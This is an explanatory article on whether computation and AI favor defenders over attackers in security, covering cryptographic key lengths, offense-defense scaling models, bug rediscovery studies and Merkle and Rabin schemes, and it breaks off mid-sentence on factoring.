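# Computational asymmetries that favor defenders, and whether more intelligence widens them

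## What it means for computation to favor the defender

In most of computer security, attackers and defenders both spend money, time and computing power, and each side can usually counter what the other has just done. A few parts of the field favor one side. The clearest case is cryptography, the mathematics of secret messages and digital signatures, which favors the defender.

In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier explains the imbalance using the key, the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. Adding one binary digit, or bit, to the key gives the defender slightly more work but doubles the attacker's. By contrast, a country that hires one more border guard pays one more salary, and an invader has one more guard to get past. Schneier places ordinary computer security much closer to the guards than to the key, because new attacks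 and new defenses keep following each other and the advantage can shift overnight.

Several other techniques give defenders an advantage somewhat like that of a cryptographic key. They include machine-checked proofs about programs, programming languages that rule out certain errors, and sandboxes that limit what a hijacked program can reach. In each case, the defender uses a little computation or rigor, and the attacker must use far more or find another way in. AI systems now do skilled work for both sides, so it matters whether these advantages survive as both sides get smarter.

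### Basic terms

An attacker is anyone who tries to make a system do something its owner has not allowed, such as reveal a file, alter a record or stop working. The defender is whoever tries to prevent this, and is often several parties. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that a company may buy antivirus software from one supplier and protection against floods of traffic from another, while its software makers issue the patches.

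A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as flaws in code. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. NIST defines the attack surface as the set of points where an attacker could try to enter a system, disturb it, or extract data from it.

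The work factor is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a defense. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* illustrates it with a four-letter password, for which there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types one guess every five seconds would need almost a month to try them all, while a computer that makes a million guesses per second would need less than half a second. A password that is adequate against manual guessing is therefore nearly worthless against such a computer. Cryptographers state work factors in bits. By NIST's measure, a system with a strength of S bits takes roughly 2^S basic operations to break.

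Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why most of computer security has no such numbers. Many protection mechanisms leave nothing to guess, so a systematic attack on them is logically impossible. The attacker instead waits for a hardware failure or looks for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

### Three senses of asymmetry

The claim that a field favors the defender can be about how much computation an attack takes today, how that amount changes as both sides grow, or what kind of fact each side has to establish. Writers often treat these as the same claim, but a field can favor the defender in one sense and not in another.

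Most people use "offense-defense balance" to mean how hard it currently is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, for given spending on each side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale*, quote a standard example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. An old rule of thumb for land war is that an attacking force also needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through.

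Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the measure must include what an operation is worth to each side as well as its cost. An attack can succeed technically and still not be worth what the attacker spent on it. Her main case is Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. A policy brief on her work from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and achieved relatively little.

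Garfinkel and Dafoe's own concern is growth. Lynn-Jones's definition implies that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, then $6 million just offsets $2 million, and nothing guarantees this. They therefore let the balance vary with the level of spending. Take what the defender spends, find the least an attacker must spend to reach some chosen level of success, and divide the first figure by the second:

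ratio = defender's spending ÷ attacker's minimum spending

The higher the ratio of the defender's computation to the attacker's, the easier the attack. If this ratio falls as the defender uses more computation, growth in computation favors the defender. For an ideal cipher, each bit added to the key roughly halves the ratio.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a border wall also qualifies the contrast between keys and guards. A complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half a wall, because an attacker can walk around the half. Similarly, adding one guard changes little unless that guard closes the last gap, which may change a great deal. In simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. They call this pattern OD-scaling.

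Neither the ratio nor its trend describes the logical form of the task, which is where the pessimism about computer security mostly comes from.

### One flaw versus all flaws

An attacker needs to find only one flaw and can confirm it by trying the exploit. The defender has to show that no flaw exists, which no single test can establish. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a "negative kind of requirement", hard to prove because the defender must have anticipated every possible threat.

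Saghir, in *The verification asymmetry* (2026), describes offense as making an existential claim and defense as making a universal one. He relies on the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra, in the same work, allowed an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, since testing every input does prove such a function correct. The exception seldom helps, because although a function of one byte has only 256 possible inputs, a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, too many for any computer to try.

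*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates the defender's disadvantage with a large program containing a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours a year, ten thousand times as many as Paddy. After a year, Paddy has found about one bug and Brian about 10,000, but Brian's are only 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that they include Paddy's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what his assumptions yield.) Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding that one bug, and by then Paddy would have found dozens more.

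The example assumes that the two men draw their bugs at random from the same large pool. Lohn considers the alternative, in which the better searcher finds every bug the weaker one finds, and more. Paddy then has no bugs that Brian lacks, and an attacker would need to be at least as capable as the defender. Which case better describes AI bug finders is an important empirical question.

A second complication is that an attacker who gets in often has more steps to complete. Lohn lists "attackers only need one success" among nine arguments for an offensive advantage, and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among nine for a defensive one. Both can be true, because a breach is what the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes as an "OR-of-ANDs": any one path into a system is enough, but every step along that path has to work. If a path has five steps and each works half the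 time, a single attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, but a hundred independent attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. So a defender gains by adding steps and loses when attempts become easier to repeat, unless failed attempts reveal the attacker, as they sometimes do.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a result that gives some idea of how much the universal standard matters in practice. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, a statistically significant lead for defense. The lead was no longer significant when a defense counted as successful only if it kept the service running and prevented every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the gap had disappeared. Still, whether the defenders appeared to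 be ahead depended on whether they had to stop most attacks or all of them.

Saghir also expects AI's offensive skill to improve faster than its defensive skill. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and receives a score. An exploit is easy to score, but a defensive system's "all clear" is hard to score because a missed attack looks the same as no attack at the time, and the truth may not come out for months. He grants that defenders can run the same offensive agents against their own systems, but this only trains a defense against attacks those agents can make.

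### How a proof or a hard problem changes the contest

Cryptography shows that defense can work even when the attacker needs only one success. A codebreaker, like the attacker in Anderson's story, has to find just one thing, the right key, and can recognize it by trying it. But success is far rarer in cryptography. Paddy's program contains a million flaws, and a thousand hours of work is enough to find one. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so an attacker with no shortcut can't find it.

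That "if" is a hardness assumption, an unproven belief that no efficient method solves a given mathematical problem. Lohn notes that most encryption in use today rests on such beliefs. The defender now relies on a claim about every possible method of solving one well-studied problem, rather than a claim about every possible flaw in a system. This is a much better position, but the claim is still universal.

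A proof is a finite chain of reasoning that covers every input at once, including the 2¹²⁸ that nobody could test, and a computer can check it line by line. To rule out a kind of flaw, the defender needs to find only one valid proof, just as the attacker needs to find only one flaw. Once the defender has that proof, there is no flaw of that kind for an attacker to find. Lohn concludes that even a superintelligent AI could not break such software directly. It would have to attack the proof's assumptions, such as the reliability of the hardware, and defenders could concentrate on the smaller job of protecting those. A proof also covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Saghir mentions proof as a way to establish that no bugs remain but doubts that it scales, though the effort it takes could change.

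Anderson saw two other ways out of the problem he described. A single fix may remove a whole class of bugs. For example, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) may eliminate one common kind of memory error everywhere. Or designers may make the security-critical part of a system so small that defenders can find all its bugs. He doubted that designers would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so put off the developers a software platform needs to attract.

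### What "more intelligence" can mean

The effect of more capable AI on these asymmetries depends on whether it means more computing, better algorithms, cheaper skilled labor, or unequal access to any of these.

More computing, with methods unchanged, lets an attacker try more keys per second, but the defender can cancel the gain with a slightly longer key. In a search for bugs, more computing for both sides can shift the advantage from the attacker to the defender. If Paddy and Brian each had a thousand times their original hours, Paddy would find about 1,000 bugs in a year, Brian would find all but about 45 of the million, and the chance that Paddy had found even one that Brian missed would be below 5%. The advantage would move to Brian even though the ratio of their efforts was still ten thousand to one and the logical form of their tasks was the same. This assumes that Brian can repair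 what he finds and that nobody adds new bugs in the meantime.

Better algorithms are more dangerous to a defense that rests on a work factor, because any estimate of a work factor depends on an assumed method of attack. An attacker who guesses that people choose real words as four-letter passwords can usually succeed by trying a few thousand combinations instead of all 456,976. A mathematical discovery could similarly reduce the work needed to break a cipher, and lengthening the key might not restore its security. Lohn thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could break current encryption but might also help design provably secure replacements. Better ways of finding proofs would also help defenders of software.

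Cheaper skilled labor can weaken defenses that have held mainly because attackers were short of time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that stealing data from the credit bureau Equifax took months of effort, whereas AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. Attackers may therefore find it worthwhile to target small organizations that never justified a month of skilled work. But those organizations could never afford skilled defenders either, and Lohn expects that widely available expert AI would let them protect themselves about as well as the largest companies do. The Belfer Center's brief attributes most of the apparent offensive advantage to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management. If that is right, defenders have more to gain from cheap skilled labor.

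Unequal access to AI can undo any of these effects. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as arrivals in a queue that defenders work to clear. When AI speeds up both sides fourfold, all the rates in the model rise together. When it speeds up only the attackers, unrepaired vulnerabilities accumulate and successful exploits rise more than proportionally. The parameters are illustrative, but the situation is plausible. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes under-resourced organizations with old systems that face AI-assisted attackers and lack the capacity to adopt AI defenses. Developers can also give defenders the advantage by releasing their strongest models to vetted defenders first.

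The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, and holds that the answer depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. Schneier likewise says it is unclear who will win the arms race in software. A narrower question, about defenses that rest on proofs and hard problems, is whether more intelligence on both sides widens the defender's advantage, leaves it unchanged or destroys it. Another is why some fields have such an advantage while others, perhaps including biology, seem to have none.

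## How the balance shifts when attackers and defenders both gain resources

Suppose AI lets attackers find twice as many software flaws to exploit and defenders find twice as many to repair. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 model, either side can gain from this change, depending on how much of the software the two had already searched.

The model starts from a contest success function, a tool economists use to relate each side's effort to the outcome of a conflict. If the attacker invests A and the defender invests D, the function F gives the success S that the attacker can expect:

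E[S] = F(A, D)

Investments can be in dollars or in units of capability, and success can mean anything from territory captured to files stolen. Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the offense-defense balance from F. One is the ratio described earlier, which they call the ratio-for-success. For a chosen level of success S*, it is

ratio-for-success = D ÷ min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

The other, success-from-a-ratio, holds the ratio between the two budgets constant and tracks how well the attacker does as both grow. If the defender always invests R times as much as the attacker, it is

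success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R, D)

Here too, a higher value means an easier attack, and OD-scaling means that the value rises with D at first and later falls.

### The zero-day model

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the attacker knows and the defender does not. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for zero-days, the defender's system contains N vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average until none are left. The two sides search independently, nobody adds new vulnerabilities, and a flaw that the defender finds is of no further use to the attacker. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A) flaws, the defender misses a share (N − min(N, D))/N of them, and the expected number of zero-days is the product:

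E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Attacker effort needed for one zero-day | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 5 | 1.6 |
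| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 | impossible | none |

If AI doubles both sides' productivity when each puts in 2 units, the attacker's zero-days rise from 1.6 to 2.4. If each puts in 5 units, the same doubling reduces them from 2.5 to none.

Putting in more effort than the defender helps the attacker only up to a point. If the defender puts in 5 units of effort and the attacker puts in twice that, the attacker can expect 5 zero-days, because the attacker finds all ten flaws and the defender misses half. If the defender puts in 10 units, the attacker gets none, even with a thousand times the defender's effort. The number of zero-days is also only a rough guide to damage, since some attacks need several at once (Stuxnet used four).

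### Gap exploitation and defensive saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early phase "gap exploitation". When both sides have searched only a little, they have mostly looked in different places, so the defender has missed nearly everything the attacker finds. In the later phase, "defensive saturation", the defender has covered so much of the attack surface that few gaps remain, however hard the attacker looks.

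The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion, where the defender must spread an army along a border while the attacker can mass troops at a few points. Suppose the border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and one unit of defenders can stop two units of attackers. If each army has 1 unit, 0.8 units of attackers get through. With 3 units each, 1.2 get through, and with 5 units each, none do. The defender can stop the invasion with the border only half full because defending a point is easier than attacking it.

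Four conditions together are enough to produce OD-scaling, though it can also arise without them:

- *Local defense superiority*: an attack at any point fails if the defender has covered that point fully.
- *Defensive saturation*: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- *Gap exploitation*: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where the defender's coverage is much thinner.
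- *Aggregative success*: the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any.

Missile defense probably lacks saturation. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through on average, so the ship takes one hit if the enemy fires four missiles and ten if it fires forty, even though the ship fires more interceptors to match. Firing enough interceptors to stop every missile is implausible because they would get in each other's way. Without saturation, growth on both sides favors the attacker indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, though far from certain. They left attacks with pathogens for future work.

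### New bugs

Real software keeps changing, so the assumption that nobody adds vulnerabilities is false over any long period. Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) lists new features, suppliers' updates and new employees among the sources of new openings for attackers, and notes that a security fix can itself introduce a flaw.

If developers add 10 flaws a month and defenders find and fix a fifth of the existing flaws each month, the number of unfixed flaws settles at 50. If defenders double their rate, the number falls to 25, but if AI also helps developers write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, it returns to 50. In the queueing model described earlier, from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, the long-run distribution of open vulnerabilities likewise stays the same when all the rates rise by the same factor.

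Garfinkel and Dafoe accept the point, and expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if search tools can find a large majority of a system's vulnerabilities faster than developers introduce new ones. So it matters whether AI improves the code people ship as well as the search for flaws in it.

### Whether attackers and defenders find the same bugs

Researchers have argued longest about the assumption of independent discovery. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* also assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw is then at most the share of all flaws found during the program's life. If that share were large, the supply of unfound flaws would shrink and discoveries would become rarer as a program aged. Rescorla looked for such a decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 and found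 no clear one. The supply therefore seemed effectively infinite, which would mean that defenders hardly ever find the flaws that attackers hold.

Publishing a flaw also does harm, because it alerts every attacker while many users have yet to install the repair. Rescorla compared this harm with the harm of staying silent. Let p be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_public the damage after publication, and C_private the extra damage from secret attacks before it. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

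p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

If secret attacks did a quarter as much damage as public ones, p would have to exceed 80%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that their model agrees with Rescorla when effort is low. With 1,000 flaws and 10 units of effort on each side, the attacker keeps 9.9 of the 10 flaws found. But if the number of flaws is finite, enough effort must exhaust them. The disagreement is therefore about how many flaws there are compared with the effort that defenders can apply.

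The evidence is mixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe concede that the best study available to them, from the RAND Corporation, supported Rescorla, though not conclusively. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) describes the study's data, which covered 207 vulnerabilities that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016. They lasted 6.9 years on average, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

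*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), by contrast, used cleaner data on the operating system OpenBSD and found signs that its supply of vulnerabilities was running down. A later update still found a decline, though it was slower and started later. Ozment also found that people working separately often reported the same flaws in Microsoft products within a fairly short time. Nobody can measure the most important overlap, between the secret stockpiles of rival governments. The security researcher Dave Aitel told CyberScoop that comparing American, Chinese and Russian holdings would require a clearance from all three countries.

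Rescorla's critics also doubted that discovery is random. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study.

If Simon was right, defenders benefit. In the ten-flaw system with 5 units of effort on each side, the attacker has 2.5 zero-days if the searches are independent and none if both sides find the flaws in the same order, as in the case Lohn considered. An attacker who puts in 7 units has 3.5 zero-days if the searches are independent and 2 if the order is the same. Correlation therefore helps even a defender who searches less than the attacker, although the benefit shrinks as the attacker approaches a complete search.

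Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimized tools might make discoveries more correlated than those from human searches. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *PROBE*, which compared the output of AI coding agents with 2,457 bugs that the human maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed. Among bugs of the same type, repeated runs of the model GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the human fixes. Different models also tended to find the same bugs. When all nine Luna runs found a human-fixed bug, other models found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when no Luna run did.

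These were ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, but if the pattern also holds for security flaws, a defender who runs similar models first can find many of the flaws an AI-equipped attacker would find. A defender who relies on human reviewers would get much less of this benefit. Even a defender with the same model as the attacker can't rely on a single scan, since on average only 57% of what one Luna run reported was also reported by another.

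### Diminishing returns and incomplete repairs

Returns to effort are also nonlinear. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) showed that the first zero-day in a new product takes considerably longer to appear than the second or third, so early effort can bring increasing returns. Later, returns diminish. When Paina and colleagues raised the cost of a Luna search about sixteenfold, from $8 to $131, the share of human-fixed bugs it found only about tripled, from 5.3% to 17.3%.

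OD-scaling still occurs under a simple form of diminishing returns. Suppose each unit of effort turns up one of the ten flaws at random, including flaws the searcher has already found. The attacker's zero-days then peak at an average of about 2.5 when each side puts in 7 units, and fall to 2.3 at 10 units, 1.1 at 20 and 0.05 at 50. The defender still gains eventually, but needs far more effort than without diminishing returns, and the average number of zero-days never reaches zero.

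A long tail of rare bugs is a bigger problem for the model. Paina and colleagues found that a good statistical description of the agents' output combined a stable core of bugs that most runs find with an infinite pool of rare ones. If the number of distinct bugs a side finds keeps growing as the square root of its effort, quadrupling both sides' effort doubles the attacker's zero-days, and the phase that favors the defender never comes. A program may contain too many bugs for any practical search to find them all, even though their number is finite. Rescorla believed roughly this about the software of his day.

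The model also assumes that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it, and it is very sensitive to this. Suppose defenders successfully repair only a share q of the flaws they find, and that attackers can still use the rest. In the ten-flaw system with x units of effort on each side, up to 10, the attacker then has

x × (1 − qx/10)

usable flaws. At q = 0.9, one flaw remains after both sides have found everything. At q = 0.5, the attacker's total climbs from 1.8 at 2 units to 5 at 10 units and never turns down. If defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, more discovery on both sides helps the attacker all the way. What fails in this case is local defense superiority, because the defender has found the flaw and the attack still works.

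Repairs fail for several reasons. Some are wrong, and *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) warns that a repair that stops the original exploit may not stop the next one. Others are delayed because a person has to check them. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes attackers who can automate discovery while defenders depend on human review of both bug reports and repairs. Many users also don't install repairs promptly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

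Murphy and Stone object more broadly that the model is of little use to organizations that barely invest in defense. If D is zero, every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day, and growth helps only the attacker. Neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble while skilled attackers were scarce, but Murphy and Stone expect cheaper attacks to make it a bad one.

### Would greater intelligence favor defenders in general?

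Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools as extra effort on a fixed task. Other writers make broader, less formal arguments about intelligence itself.

The most hopeful is AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's one-paragraph note, *Exponentially harder isn't hard enough yet*. Irving conjectures that defenders may have the same exponential advantage as in cryptography in many other contests, such as choosing good political representatives or not overpaying for advertised goods. He suggests that people are not yet intelligent enough as defenders to make attacks prohibitively hard.

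A weak defender could easily overlook an advantage that grows with resources. Suppose an attack takes 2^(k/10) units of work when the defender does k units. A defender who does 20 units forces the attacker to do only 4 and appears to be losing badly. If the defender does 100 units, the attacker must do 1,024, and if the defender does 200, the attacker must do about a million.

Irving calls his idea "a hopeful thought." For it to hold in elections or advertising, defenders would need something like a cryptographic key length, which they could increase with modest effort and attackers could not get around. Nobody has identified one. A dishonest candidate who can hide the relevant facts does not have to defeat a voter's careful reasoning, and no hardness assumption makes hiding facts difficult.

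In *AI Safety Paradox*, the AI entrepreneur Richard Socher relies on falling costs instead. He supposes that a system can be attacked in a large but finite number of ways, and that defending against each costs c, mostly for intelligence. A defender with budget B can then block B/c of them. If there are 50,000 possible attacks and the budget is $1 million, the defender can block 1,000 of them (2%) at $1,000 each, or all of them at $20 each. His argument describes defensive saturation in terms of money, without the earlier phase in which cheaper intelligence helps the attacker.

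Socher states most of the conditions his argument requires. The number of attacks must be finite, and attackers' costs must not fall dramatically while defenders' costs stay the same. The more doubtful condition is that intelligence remains the main cost of defense as it gets cheaper. Once intelligence is nearly free, the remaining costs are testing a repair and installing it on every machine, or manufacturing a vaccine and persuading people to take it. Socher also applies the argument to disease, and uses an AI agent's analysis to estimate that viruses have about 40,000 viable variations. Even if the figure is right, nobody could take 40,000 vaccines. In another debate about AI and defense, Chris Said similarly objected that people would be reluctant to take even hundreds, and that the immune system limits how well broad vaccines can work.

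Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, looks for limits that apply to any intelligence. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he points out that computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources that any possible method would need. Answers to NP-complete problems, such as fitting the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit, are easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Adams proposes that people use hard problems to build barriers against dangerous AI, as cryptographers do against codebreakers. He expects even a superintelligence to run into many such problems in the natural world.

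He concedes that nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack efficient solutions (the P versus NP question), though he reports that all serious researchers believe they do. Even a proof would not be enough for his purpose, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases of a problem, while an attacker needs to solve only the case at hand, and often an approximate answer will do. Cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every case a defender generates.

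Computational hardness limits both sides. Defenders, for example, must find every flaw in a large program, which is also a hard problem. Adams's argument favors defenders only where the attacker must solve a hard problem that the defender can avoid, so it doesn't apply when the attacker can steal a password instead.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) doubts that the balance will move much in either direction. He observes that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. The rate of death in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs. He tentatively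 suggests that this is because attackers are also defenders. Invaders must hold what they conquer and hackers must protect their own secrets, so a technology that favors attack or defense need not favor any particular party.

If he is right, past stability is a good guide to how AI will affect the balance. But results can also stay stable for a while under OD-scaling. In the ten-flaw system, the attacker expects 2.4 zero-days whether each side puts in 4 units or 6. Effort can therefore grow by half without changing the result, even though the attacker would have no zero-days if each side put in 10. Tabarrok accepts that such thresholds are possible but thinks anyone who predicts one needs a lot of evidence.

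Several critics reject Tabarrok's use of war deaths to measure the balance. Ben Stewart replies that castles, cannons, machine guns and tanks each shifted the balance, and that war deaths depend on many other things. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* adds that a strong defense can prolong a war and so raise its death toll, as may have happened in the First World War. It also notes that the worst conflicts have become deadlier, since no war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but such wars then occurred several times a century. An attacker may also need only a temporary advantage, because a destroyed society gains nothing if the balance later recovers.

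Other replies concern the explanation. The commenter finm points out that if part of the defense, such as a human decision, takes a fixed amount of time, faster technology on both sides favors the attacker, even if the delay never mattered before. Wei Dai observes that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease has nothing to defend. The writer Gwern Branwen adds that the historical record would look the same whether or not such weapons were possible, because so few people have been able to build them and almost none of those people had a use for them.

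## Cryptography: why a longer key costs the attacker more than the defender

Irving starts from cryptography, where defenders already have an exponential advantage, and hopes they could gain one in politics or advertising too. A cryptographer chooses a security parameter, such as the key length, and raising it makes an attack harder. How much harder depends on the best known attack. The simplest attack is exhaustive search, which means trying every key.

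### Exhaustive search

AES encrypts much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. It is a symmetric cipher, so the sender and receiver share one secret key. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies versions with 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys. All three encrypt data in 16-byte blocks by repeating a short routine called a round. A typical round replaces each byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them together and combines the result with material from the key.

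An attacker who has one encrypted block and knows the original text can test a key by encrypting the text and comparing the result with the block. In the teaching notes *Asymmetrically Hard*, Goldberg (2024) encrypts the 16 characters "What key's used?" with a random key and discards the key. Anyone can check a proposed key instantly, but finding the right one is infeasible.

At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, trying all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible 128-bit keys would take about 10¹³ years, roughly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, the attacker would find the key halfway through, after about 5 × 10¹² years. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years to try them all.

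Moving to a 256-bit key raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14, so the defender does roughly 40% more work per block. It also squares the number of possible keys, to about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, which multiplies the attacker's work by 3.4 × 10³⁸. A full search at 10¹⁸ guesses a second would then take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years.

These figures hold only if the attacker has no faster method than exhaustive search. Triple DES, an older cipher, uses three 56-bit keys, 168 bits in all, but NIST estimates its strength at only 112 bits because an attacker can work forward from the message and backward from the encrypted text and look for a match in the middle. For AES, NIST's strength estimates equal the key lengths.

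### One-way functions and reductions

The gap comes from a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. *Merkle Puzzles*, an explainer from the ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam, compares it to breaking up a finished jigsaw puzzle. No information is lost, since most jigsaws fit together in only one way, but putting the pieces back takes much longer than scattering them.

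A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute f(x) from x, but no fast program given f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same result. "Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. One candidate is the function that takes an AES key and returns the encryption of a fixed message under that key. Nobody has proved that this function, or any other, is one-way.

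Designers usually prefer schemes with a security reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. This saves them from having to make a separate assumption about the security of each scheme. An encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 has an unusually simple reduction. The owner picks two large secret primes and publishes their product n. To send a message m, the sender transmits the remainder when m² is divided by n. Someone who knows the primes can recover m by taking a square root modulo n.

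Now suppose that an attacker has a program that finds such square roots without the primes. The attacker can use it to factor n:

1. Pick a random number r, square it, and take the remainder after division by n.
2. Give the remainder to the program, which returns a square root s. There are normally four possible roots, and the remainder contains no trace of which one the attacker started from.
3. Half the time, s is neither r nor n − r. In that case r − s shares a factor with n, and a fast method known since Euclid extracts it.

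A program that breaks Rabin's scheme by finding square roots modulo n can also be used to factor n. With n = 77 and r = 9, the square of r is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. If the program returns 2 as a square root of 4, the difference 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77. Two calls to the program are enough on average, so breaking the scheme is about as hard as factoring.

Many reductions are looser. If factoring n takes 2¹¹² operations and a reduction needs a million calls to the attacker's program, it guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least about 2⁹² operations. A reduction also covers only the attack it describes. An attacker who can persuade the owner of a basic Rabin key to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choice can learn the secret primes by following the same three steps, with the owner in place of the program.

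### Merkle's puzzles: a quadratic gap

Symmetric ciphers require the two parties to share a key already. Merkle (1978), in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, thought the only safe way to deliver one might be a trusted courier. His alternative lets two strangers agree on a key even if an eavesdropper intercepts every message. He first proposed it in 1974 for a course project at Berkeley, and the instructor rejected it, according to Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*.

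The sender creates N puzzles. Each is a short message containing an identification number and a strong secret key, encrypted under a deliberately weak key that takes about N guesses to find. The receiver picks one puzzle at random, solves it and announces its identification number. The sender looks up the matching secret key, so both now have it. An eavesdropper also has the number but can't tell which puzzle it came from, and must solve half of them on average.

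Each user therefore does about N units of work and the eavesdropper about N²/2. If N is a billion and each computer makes a billion guesses a second, the receiver needs about a second and the eavesdropper about 16 years. But an eavesdropper with ten thousand such computers needs only 14 hours. The users also have to send a billion puzzles, perhaps 30 gigabytes, to agree on a single key. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) accepts that a quadratic gap can be good enough on modern hardware, but concludes that having to send so much data probably makes the scheme impractical.

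An exponential gap is impossible for protocols like Merkle's, though he saw no reason why it should be. Barak and Mahmoody studied all protocols that use only a random oracle, an idealized scrambling function that gives an unpredictable answer to each new input. They showed that if the users consult the oracle n times each, an eavesdropper can always find the key with a number of consultations proportional to n². The best earlier attack needed about n⁶, which had left room for a protocol that takes 10⁹ operations to run and 10⁵⁴ to break. To get a larger gap, designers have turned to problems with more mathematical structure, and an attacker may find a way to exploit that structure.

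### Factoring: a sub-exponential gap

RSA, one of the first practical public-key systems, relies on such a problem. The owner again multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. If an attacker could factor a 2,048-bit product only by trying possible divisors, there would be up to 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. The fastest known general method, the number field sieve, does far better by building two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder, like 9 and 2 in the example with 77. For a product n, it takes roughly

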